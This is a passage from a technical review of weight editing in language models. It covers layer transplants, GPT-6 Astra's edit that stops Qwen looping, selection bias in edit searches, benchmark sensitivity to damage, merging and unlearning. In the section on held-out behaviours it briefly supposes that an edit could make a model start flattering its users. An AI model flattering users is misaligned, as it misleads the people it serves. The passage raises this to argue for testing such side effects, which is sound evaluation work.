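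Lee and colleagues also checked which AIME problems the gains came from. In three models, almost all of them came from problems that the donor solved and the recipient didn't, as expected if the graft had installed the donor's skill. But across the models, the gains were no more consistently related to the accuracy of the recipient's own donor than to the accuracy of the other five donors, so the pattern may reflect which problems are easier for any reasoning model. The other three models also gained on problems that neither donor nor recipient had solved. A problem counted as solved if the model's most common answer over several attempts was right, so the recipient may sometimes have found the right answer to an "unsolved" problem before the graft.

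Lee and colleagues got a larger gain by copying six layers from a medical model into the general model it came from. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. They then replaced those six layers in the medical model with the general model's. If the medical skill were only in those layers, accuracy should have fallen, but it did not. The six layers contain something the general model can use, but the medical model can get the same answers without them.

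### The share of the gap closed

Yoon and colleagues score their transplants with a metric they call recovery. It compares the recipient's gain with the gap between donor and recipient:

Recovery = 100 × (edited − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

A recovery of 100% means the edited model matches the donor. For the medical graft, the gap was 9.8 points (73.0% minus 63.2%) and the gain was 6.4 points, so the recovery was about 66%. This percentage is a reasonable summary because 1,273 questions are enough to measure a gap of this size.

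The metric becomes unreliable when the gap is small. Yoon and colleagues tested pairs of models on 50 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, with limits of 32 to 512 tokens on the length of the answer. For each limit, the better model was the donor. These are some of their best results:

| Models and length limit | Recipient | Donor | Edited | Gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
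| Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, 32 tokens | 6% | 8% | 12% | 6 points | 300% |
| Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, 128 tokens | 16% | 30% | 26% | 10 points | 71% |
| Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, 256 tokens | 34% | 34% | 36% | 2 points | undefined |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruction-tuned, 32 tokens | 6% | 10% | 10% | 4 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruction-tuned, 512 tokens | 6% | 30% | 14% | 8 points | 33% |

The highest recovery, 300%, is for a gain of 6 points, while the 8-point gain in the bottom row is a recovery of only 33% because its donor was much better. In the top row, the recipient solved three of the 50 problems, the donor four and the edited model six. Recovery would have been 150% if the donor had solved one more problem, and undefined if it had solved one fewer, because the gap would have been zero. With 50 problems, a score of 8% has a standard error of about 3.8 points, nearly twice the 2-point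 gap in the denominator.

Yoon and colleagues interpret the 300% as a sign of synergy between the transplanted matrices and the rest of the recipient. That is possible, but three extra problems are weak evidence, especially since the team tried five transplant sizes, from 8 to 128 matrices, and reported the best one for each limit. If transplants only changed at random which problems the recipient solved, without improving its average score, the best of five would still usually beat its original score.

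Few models can solve a competition problem step by step in 32 tokens, so at that limit the score depends heavily on whether the model gets to an answer at all. Of the two Gemma models, the base model scored higher at 32 tokens, 10% to 6%, and became the donor. At 256 tokens, the instruction-tuned model led by 36% to 6%. Since the donor was weaker at math when given more tokens, the transplant is unlikely to have added mathematical ability and probably made the answers shorter instead.

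### Copying weights and inserting activations

Researchers can also insert activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. In activation patching, they save part of a model's internal activity on one prompt and substitute it for the corresponding activity during another run. If the output improves, the later layers can use the inserted result, but this doesn't show that the model could have computed it. Copied weights have to compute the result on every prompt, using whatever the recipient's earlier layers supply. A successful weight transplant is therefore stronger evidence that the recipient has gained a working mechanism. A failed transplant is ambiguous, because the copied weights may work but lack the inputs they need.

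In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used both techniques on small Pythia models, which have many public training checkpoints. The models had to supply the next name in sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models give the repeated name, here "John", a higher score. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-weight model scored the right name higher in only 31.7% of cases. The right name's score minus the repeated name's score averaged −0.753, compared with +3.790 at the end of training.

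Dahiya and Blondin first replaced the activations at the second "John" with activations from a sentence that had "Alice" in that position. The difference rose from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model preferred the right name on average. Replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size raised the difference almost as much, to +0.167. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from removing the original activations, which had been pushing the model towards the wrong name, and not from information in the inserted ones. This unblocking closed about a fifth of the gap to the finished model.

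For the weight transplant, they found the attention head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model and copied its weights into the early checkpoint. In three sizes of Pythia, this closed 35 to 68% of the gap. The gap is large here, so these percentages are much steadier than Yoon and colleagues' 300%. In the smallest model, the same head had directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name before the transplant, so the copied weights installed a mechanism that was barely present. But that mechanism works by suppressing a wrong answer, so an edit can install a new mechanism that serves only to unblock an existing capability.

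### A sixfold gain from fixing loops

The question reached a wider public in November 2026 through a direct edit that used no donor. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's largest models, to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. They use the term weight-space programming for edits in which a language model studies another network and decides how to change its weights. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run Qwen on practice problems in up to 50 batches.

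Qwen3.5-0.8B can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which its developers call thinking mode. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the length limit. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra dealt with this. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a piece of useful reasoning and a looping version of it, and averaged Qwen's activations over each kind. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u in which the activations move when the model loops. Astra then changed columns of the matrices through which two feed-forward parts write their output:

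w_new = w − 6(u · w)u

Here w is one column and u has length 1. The 6 reverses the part of the column that points along u and makes it five times as large, so the column now pushes the model away from looping. A 1 in place of the 6 would just delete that part. Astra edited 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, for a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results from the researchers' logs:

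| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The change in the last row explains most of the change in the first. Only 7% of the original model's answers ended before the limit of 32,768 tokens, so it could hardly have scored much above 7%, even if it was good at mathematics. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, also tripled, and adding mathematical skill probably wouldn't have caused that. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), Takehi and colleagues give the same explanation, writing that fixing loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". The post's opening summary describes the loops before it gives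 the two MATH-500 scores, but headlines presented the result as a sixfold improvement in mathematics.

The edit's small size also makes installation unlikely. Barry chose the columns and strengths with a linear program, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. His version needs only eight columns per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The whole edit consists of one direction with 1,024 entries and 16 strengths, which leaves very little room for a general skill. When Barry replaced Astra's direction with one computed from Qwen's own looping and productive text, the edit still scored 47.8%.

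Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit, though stored in the weights, is a form of activation steering. When the changed matrix is multiplied by the model's activations, it adds u to the output in an amount that depends on those activations.

### The same model without the fault

As a control, Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain that Astra described as "not established". Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls this a fair negative control, and the result fits the view that the edit removes an obstacle. But Gemma also has about a third as many weights as Qwen and differs in many other ways. Astra may have failed because there was little looping to fix, or because it didn't find an edit that would have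 worked.

A cleaner comparison is to run the unedited Qwen model with thinking mode off, which is how its developers ship it. They also warn in their documentation that this model is prone to loops when thinking is on. Novaknown describes a GitHub user who first reproduced the original result, a score of 7.2% with 93.1% of answers reaching the length limit. The user then tested the unedited model with thinking off, using the recommended settings and the same limit. It scored 44.0 to 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted, and only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the limit. When the user lowered the limit to 8,000 tokens, the score fell to 30.0%, so this figure depends on the settings too.

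A replication by Jonathan Coletti, also described by Novaknown, tested the original and edited models in both modes on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Qwen | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited Qwen | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit raises the score by 42.8 points in the left column but lowers it by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3) in the right column, where thinking is off. If the edit had installed mathematical skill, the score should have improved at least somewhat with thinking off. The edited model also did slightly worse on GSM8K and IFEval in that mode.

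Takehi and colleagues reply that they tested the model in "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that turning thinking off raises the score without fixing the weights. This is a fair defence of the edit as a repair, because Qwen almost never finished an answer when reasoning at length and now finishes two in three. But it doesn't support a claim that the edit improved Qwen's mathematics, because the natural baseline for that is the unedited model's best score. Settings also matter within thinking mode. Qwen's documentation recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition problems, whereas Takehi and colleagues used 0.6 and 32,768. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random, which might have broken some of the loops without any edit.

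Other critics question how much credit Astra deserves. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that Qwen had a specific looping problem and was not simply bad at mathematics, and that a competent researcher would have fixed it in the same way. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the summary groups this experiment with others in which Astra read raw weights without tools, although here Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model. Both objections concern Astra's abilities and leave open whether another search, on another task, could install something new.

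### Sixteen more searches

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches across seven benchmarks, with Astra editing Qwen3.5-0.8B and the much stronger Qwen3.5-9B. Astra saw only development questions while finding and comparing edits, and Hu and colleagues then tested the edits on held-out questions. The table gives the best gain Astra saw during development and the gain on the held-out test.

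| Model and benchmark | Best development gain | Held-out gain | Astra's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, mathematics | +43.75 | +29.45 | Edit |
| 0.8B, medical questions | +17.19 | +0.24 | Original weights |
| 0.8B, scientific coding | +38.89 | 0.00 | Edit |
| 9B, mathematics | +29.69 | −0.35 | Original weights |
| 9B, medical questions | +6.82 | −1.11 | Original weights |
| 9B, science problems | +12.50 | +3.03 | Edit |

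Selection explains part of the shrinkage. If an editor tries many edits on a small set of questions, the winner was probably lucky on those questions. In the first mathematics search on the small model, six settings of the edit's strength, including zero, gave 7, 22, 25, 28, 21 and 18 right answers on 48 development questions. Astra kept the strength that gave 28, a gain of 43.75 points over the unedited model. On six fresh sets with 1,152 questions in total, the gain was 31.1 points, close to the 29.45 on the held-out test. The edit worked, but its gain on the questions used to choose it was more than a third larger than its gain on new questions.

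Luck is not the only cause, because the development and held-out tests also differed. In mathematics, the unedited 9B model scored 54.7% on its development questions and 97.7% on the held-out test, so the two tests can't have been equally hard. Astra could choose the questions and the length limit for each development run, and its edit may have helped only on harder questions or under a tighter limit. In scientific coding, the development test scored each step separately, with correct code supplied for the earlier steps, while the held-out test required the model to complete a whole chain of steps by itself.

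In six of the 16 searches, Astra went back to the original weights, often after testing its candidate on fresh questions. One candidate for medical questions cut the number of answers that reached the length limit from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but right answers fell slightly, from 1,376 to 1,356. Letting more answers finish didn't improve the score, presumably because the model didn't know the medicine.

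Hu and colleagues ran the mathematics search on the small model three times. All three edits changed the same matrix in layer 23, with very different results:

| Search | Weights changed | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The smallest edit gave the largest gain, and an edit a thousand times as large gave the smallest. Three searches are too few to establish how gain depends on size, but they show that the number of changed weights is a poor guide to what an edit achieves. Part of the spread in gains may also come from differences between the searches. The second began with instructions to look for loops, and Hu and colleagues broadened its goal only after 46 of its 50 runs of the model.

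Astra reached a similar diagnosis in the first and third searches, although the instructions in neither favoured one. In the first, it built a direction from words of doubt such as "Wait" and "Maybe" minus words of progress such as "Therefore", then subtracted it in one column of the matrix. Lee and colleagues had added "Wait" to make models reason for longer, but here the word was a symptom of the fault. The mathematics edit also raised the small model's score on science problems by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 from the search aimed at science problems. We would expect this if both edits relieved a common fault. The model solved none of 64 hard competition problems before or after the edit.

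These searches have the same baseline problem. Hu and colleagues tested with thinking on and a temperature of 0.6, the conditions under which the small model loops. Their best mathematics edit brought it to 37.8% on MATH-500, below the unedited model's score with thinking off in both re-runs. Part of the gain may be unblocking even for the 9B model, which loops far less. In development, its instruction-following edit added 32 right answers out of 1,920, while the number of answers that reached the limit fell from 58 to 2.

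### Controls for a claim of installation

To claim that an edit installed a capability, a researcher has to show that the unedited model didn't have it. The fairest comparison gives each model its own best settings. In Coletti's replication, the best score was 50.2% for the edited Qwen and 45.8% for the unedited one, so the advantage is 4.4 points instead of 42.8. With one answer to each of 500 questions, the standard error of such a difference would be about 3 points, so most of that advantage could be due to chance. Sampling each problem many times would make the comparison stricter. If the unedited model finds the right answer in a few of 50 attempts, it already had the ability, and the edit made success more common.

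The researcher should also test the edit where the suspected obstacle is absent, ideally on the same model with different settings, so that nothing else changes. If no such setting exists, forcing the model to continue its output or raising its length limit can remove some obstacles without changing its weights. If the edit still produces a gain without the obstacle, that is better evidence that it installed a capability, though it could have removed some other obstacle instead.

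The search for an edit and the generation of answers both involve chance, so both need to be repeated. Hu and colleagues' three attempts at the search gave gains of 5 to 29 points. Takehi and colleagues ran one search for each budget, and Maier points out that the results were uneven, with IFEval scores of 49.0% for 10 batches and 39.9% for 25. In a separate experiment by Lee and colleagues on generating answers, an unedited model solved 30, 39 and 35 of the same 87 problems in three runs, a spread of ten percentage points. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it could easily show a gain of that size by chance.

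Fresh test items guard against selection, and they should include new wordings as well as new problems. Fact edits often fail on paraphrases, but it is much less clear whether edits that add a new task do too. Yoon and colleagues told every model to solve the problem step by step and put only the final answer in a box. Their gains could therefore come from better mathematics or from better handling of that one instruction. Testing a few paraphrases of the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

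## Which tests reveal damage to general capabilities?

Until 2024, researchers who edited facts usually looked for side effects by asking the model about a few unrelated facts, a check called locality, but a badly damaged model can pass it. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited model got a perfect locality score, but its perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275. Its accuracy on PIQA, which asks everyday physical questions with two options each, fell from 70.8% to 54.6%, not far above guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy almost unchanged.

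### How the damage came to light

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarising and dialogue. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, a method that alters individual neurons linked to a fact, changed less than 1% of the weights in a Llama model with 7 billion weights but reduced its scores on every task to nearly zero.

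*The Butterfly Effect* showed that ROME could do similar harm, but only with certain facts. Single edits from CounterFact ruined GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21. For the first two models, the subjects of those facts were mostly single common words. CounterFact has about 22,000 facts, so a random sample of 100 could easily include none that cause a collapse. Running full benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so the researchers proposed perplexity as a warning sign, and counted a value above 1,000 on a set of 50 sentences as a collapse.

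In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how many edits a model can undergo before it loses general abilities. With most methods, Llama 2 7B kept its general abilities for fewer than 20 edits. PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, did little harm even after hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models they tested answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

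Li and colleagues also report that larger models lose less when edited with ROME, while size seems to make no difference with MEMIT. The second finding is weak, because a control test can reveal damage only to an ability that the model had before the edit. They tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and under MEMIT the scores on MMLU stayed at roughly 25 to 28%. Guessing gives 25%, so these models had almost no measurable ability to lose.

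### What five common tests detect

| Test | What the model does | What the test detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Predicts each token of an existing text | Broad damage to language ability | Loss of a narrow skill, and errors that build up when the model writes by itself |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, such as MMLU | Picks one of a few options | Lost knowledge in many subjects | Inability to write out an answer or to stop |
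| Multi-step mathematics, such as GSM8K | Writes a chain of steps ending in a number | Faulty steps, loops and answers that never finish | Lost facts outside mathematics |
| Code, such as HumanEval | Writes a program, which the evaluator then runs | Small slips in logic or syntax | Damage to ordinary prose |
| Instruction-following, such as IFEval | Writes freely under rules that a program can check, such as a word limit | Ignored formats and constraints | False statements in an answer that obeys every rule |

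The mathematics and code tests are sensitive because one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from the score what went wrong, because a model that makes one slip in addition and a model that writes gibberish both score zero on that problem. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, too few to measure a small loss.

Perplexity takes the least compute of the five tests, but it doesn't suit every model. Masked diffusion models fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, so they don't give an exact probability for a text. Researchers can only estimate it by masking words at random, and the variation in that estimate could hide a small change. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore compares accuracy on the same questions before and after the edit instead of perplexity.

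Papers on fact editing often combine MMLU with tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language tests such as deciding whether a film review is positive. GLUE answers are usually a single word, which makes the tests weak, and the choice of score can make them weaker. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) scores CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, by F1 on the "acceptable" label. F1 combines the share of the model's "acceptable" labels that are right with the share of acceptable sentences that the model finds. If 70% of the sentences are acceptable, a broken model that answers "acceptable" every time gets an F1 of 0.82. GLUE normally scores CoLA with a correlation, which would be zero for this model.

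Some newer work tests a wider range of capabilities. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* includes tests of commonsense, science, mathematics and instruction following (IFEval). It also includes questions that the model should decline to answer, which can reveal whether an edited model has become too likely to make up answers.

### Why multiple-choice scores outlast long answers

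A multiple-choice test, like the efficacy score for fact edits, often checks only which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the test score may not drop even when the model no longer writes the right answer.

*The Butterfly Effect* has a clear example, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The researchers used MEMIT to make 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B, leaving out the facts known to cause collapse. The last column below compares the results after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

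| Test | Form of answer | Before | After | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Two options | 78.5% | 70.7% | 73% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | Four options | 57.1% | 47.5% | 70% |
| MMLU, four subjects | Four options | 36.9% | 28.3% | 28% |
| LAMBADA (finishing a passage) | One word | 68.1% | 49.2% | 72% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | Short written answer | 20.4% | 6.9% | 34% |
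| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Short written answer | 18.6% | 1.2% | 6% |

The PIQA score suggests moderate damage, but the model had almost stopped answering general-knowledge questions correctly. It also lost most of its small lead over guessing on MMLU. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100, still far below the collapse threshold of 1,000, and the paper concludes that MEMIT preserved the model's capabilities on these edits. That threshold can identify a model that no longer produces language, but it is far too high to rule out serious damage. After the same number of ROME edits, all the scores stayed close to their original values.

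Longer answers give faults more chances to appear. Suppose an edit creates a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token that the model goes off track and doesn't recover. A one-letter answer would almost never show the fault, while a 2,000-token answer would go off track 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86% of the time. Perplexity would barely change, because it is teacher-forced, meaning that the model predicts each token from the reference text and not from its own earlier output.

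### Ten thousand edits and more

Many older methods still fail on long sequences of edits, and the failure can come late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100. Scores on GLUE and on the edits themselves were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20, so tests that stopped at round 10 would have missed the failure.

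To explain the collapse, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into input-output directions and ranked them by strength. Disturbing the strongest directions did far more harm than disturbing the weakest by the same amount, and repeated edits gradually rotated the strongest ones away from their original positions. Keeping only the top 5% by strength preserved 62.6% of performance on four GLUE tasks. That figure may overstate how much ability those directions contain, because most of these tasks have two possible answers and guessing alone would preserve much of the score. When the researchers removed the part of each edit that affected the strongest directions, existing methods could continue for up to 20,000 edits.

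Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the problem to the way changes accumulate. Plain MEMIT computes each change without regard to earlier edits, so in the worst case the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that protect earlier edits slow this growth to the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues choose each update so that the total change equals what MEMIT would compute for all the edits at once. The upper limit on the size of the weights then doesn't grow with the number of edits, provided the individual keys and changes stay within fixed bounds.

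Qwen3 8B's scores fell only slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits. MMLU went from 72.5% to 70.5%, sentiment classification from 83.0% to 81.5%, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 83.5% to 80.5%. But these tests need only short answers, and the comparison leaves out any loss from the first 1,000 edits. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that each test had only 200 questions.

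*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests up to 30,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. Three methods, including RLEdit and UltraEdit, largely kept their scores on five GLUE tasks, while the others declined rapidly. But when Liu and colleagues used RLEdit to make 6,000 edits to the same model, it scored zero even on unrelated facts, which they attribute to editing strictly one fact at a time. Reports that a method survives thousands of edits therefore need to include the number of facts in each update.

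Stability can also mean that the edits changed little. In the multiple-choice test described earlier, UltraEdit hardly made a model more likely to choose the new fact.

Edits made from free text damage a model more than edits to single facts. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two existing methods brought Qwen2.5 7B's scores close to zero on three GLUE tasks after 100 such edits, and a third did so by 500. Each of these tasks has two possible answers, so a score near zero means the model had stopped giving valid answers. The paper's own method kept scores near their original level through all 500 edits.

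*Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that after medical facts were edited into Llama models with MEMIT, scores on GSM8K and the trivia test TriviaQA fell to zero, and the models' outputs were nonsense such as random punctuation. AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 edits. In 2024, most methods could make only dozens of edits without severely damaging general abilities, and a few could make hundreds or thousands. The best methods can now make tens of thousands, but the evidence for the longest sequences comes mainly from short classification tasks.

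### What an average hides

*EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept more than 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. Scores on most tasks changed little, but they fell more on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Someone who needed the model for that task could not detect the loss by looking only at the average.

A single test's overall score can also hide damage, because newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that such gains don't make up for the losses. For example, a model that learns about one American president may still have forgotten another. They therefore measure forgetting, the share of questions that go from right to wrong, separately from backward transfer, the share that go from wrong to right.

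Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong before the edit | 30 | 170 |

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 79% after an edit, but 70 answers have changed, 40 of them from right to wrong. Reading those 40 questions might show that most concern one subject, which neither average would reveal.

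Some of those changes may be lucky guesses that turned into unlucky ones. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If a₀ and a₁ are accuracy before and after, the share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance is

F_chance = (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

With four options, the example gives 0.20 × 0.21 / 3 = 0.014, or 14 chance losses. The formula for chance gains also gives 14. Subtracting 14 from each count leaves 26 losses and 16 gains, which still differ by 10.

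The formula also assumes that guesses before and after the edit are independent. This is doubtful for a small edit, because a model that guessed "B" before will probably guess "B" again. If accuracy had fallen from 50% to 49%, the formula would give 85 chance losses, more than the 40 losses that occurred, and the corrected forgetting would be zero. Reports should therefore give the raw counts alongside the corrected ones.

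Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training. They used 12 benchmarks with about 100 subdivisions. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate if it is from 10 to 20%, and high if it is above 20%.

| Further training | Forgetting | Gains on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Small |
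| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but high in culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Small, except in written mathematics |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

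These models were trained in the ordinary way rather than edited, but the donor models used in parameter transfer come from the same kinds of training. A task vector could therefore transfer some of this forgetting along with the skill.

A model can also start getting a question wrong even if the knowledge is intact. Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs and found coding models that put the right answer inside a program, and others that answered with a number when the question asked for a letter. An automatic scorer can mark both as wrong. Checking some of the newly wrong answers by hand, or with a model as judge, helps distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to follow instructions.

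### What size of drop can a test detect?

In the example, 40 answers got worse and 30 got better. If the edit did no net harm, each changed answer was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. The observed difference of 10 is only about 1.2 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce at least 40 losses about 14% of the time.

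This is a version of McNemar's test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted to detect damage in language models. It ignores the 930 questions on which both models did equally well or badly. With N questions, of which a share p change between right and wrong, the standard error of the drop in accuracy is approximately

√(p / N)

In the example, this is √(0.07 / 1,000), or 0.84 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give 1.8 points, and real damage would more often be mistaken for noise. Researchers can use the smaller figure only if they keep the result for each question.

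A benchmark with 500 questions, such as MATH-500, can detect only fairly large drops. The table uses a one-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Share of answers that change | Standard error | Smallest drop that counts as significant | True drop that the test would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
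| 20% | 2.0 points | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |

An edit that lowers accuracy by two points would therefore usually go undetected on 500 questions if 10% of the answers changed. With 200 questions, even an observed drop of 3.5 points would not be significant, so the declines of 1.5 to 3 points on Qwen3 8B could be chance, but the tests also can't rule out real losses of that size.

Kübler and colleagues detected real drops as small as 0.3 points, which takes about 30,000 questions if 10% of the answers change. They also found that leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change saves computing time without making the test less sensitive. This cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half. The shorter test is only good for comparing two models, since a model's accuracy on it doesn't describe its performance on the full benchmark.

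Even without an edit, a model may give different answers to the same question at a temperature of zero, because rounding errors differ between machines and even between batches of requests. Running the unedited model twice shows how many changes to expect from this alone. These rounding errors matter most for long reasoning, where Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9% from such causes.

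### Choosing benchmarks for merged models

Harmon and colleagues tested whether merging a model with the version it came from restores what training made it forget. They averaged the two sets of weights in various proportions, which is the same as applying the task vector with a coefficient below 1. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and OpenThinker3 7B, mixing in even a little of the earlier model made performance worse. OpenThinker 7B improved slightly overall, but with moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't yet reliably reduce forgetting, though they merged only two models at a time, and those models may have been unusually far apart.

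*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested six merging methods on four base models, using 12 fine-tuned versions of each and 16 benchmarks. When all 12 were merged, task arithmetic raised average accuracy by 1.02 points over the base model, and TIES-Merging raised it by 0.13. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which work on the main directions of each weight matrix, lowered it by 2.36 and 5.36 points, respectively.

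The gain from task arithmetic is small but consistent. With six or more donors, every combination the researchers tried beat the base model. But these results are not independent, because the researchers drew every combination from the same 12 donors and tested them all on the same questions. Any two groups of ten, for example, share at least eight donors.

The averages again hide large differences between tasks. Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.48 points on average with Iso-C and 12 donors, but the same method produced the study's largest gain on any task, 13.07% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning.

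The choice of benchmarks also limits what damage the study could detect. All 16 are multiple-choice, and the researchers ran them without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive. They count HellaSwag and WinoGrande as tests of instruction-following, but both only require the model to pick the option that best fits a passage. A merged model could do well on all 16 and still get stuck repeating itself, ignore a word limit or write code that doesn't run.

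An evaluation of a merged model needs some tests with long written answers to find such faults, as well as a test of each donor's speciality. Written answers can also reveal gains that multiple-choice tests miss. For example, when Lin and colleagues moved a task vector between versions of Llama, the score fell slightly on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but rose substantially on IFEval, which uses written answers.

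## Which held-out behaviours reveal side effects that general benchmarks miss?

A developer who removes a model's knowledge of anthrax weapons probably still wants it to answer questions about vaccines. General benchmarks are poor at detecting the loss of such related knowledge because they spread their questions over many subjects. MMLU has 14,042 test questions. If 100 of them were about a topic close to the one removed, and the edited model got 50 more of these wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points.

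The first-order formula given earlier implies that damage is most likely close to the target. An editor wants the product of the edit and the gradient to be large on target inputs. Inputs that use the same weights in similar ways have similar gradients, so the product tends to be large for them too.

Behavioural tendencies, such as how readily a model follows instructions or agrees with the user, are at risk for a different reason. They affect nearly every reply, but tests with right answers rarely reveal them. A model could start flattering its users and still get the same score on MMLU. It therefore helps to choose tests by how closely they relate to the edit's target, starting with facts that overlap with it and ending with traits that seem unrelated.

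### Facts that other documents also contain

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove an article about an earthquake from a model. The model should no longer reproduce the article's wording or anything that only this article reported, but it should still answer questions about the earthquake, because Wikipedia describes it too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this. They used GPT-4 to invent 120 professors with 20 facts each, such as a birthplace and a hobby, and to write them up in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also includes 12 who appear in no other.

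They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried nine methods of removing the first. The reference model was fine-tuned on only the other four. The first three columns measure word overlap with the right answers, and the last is the average score on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | General benchmarks |
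|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then subtraction | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

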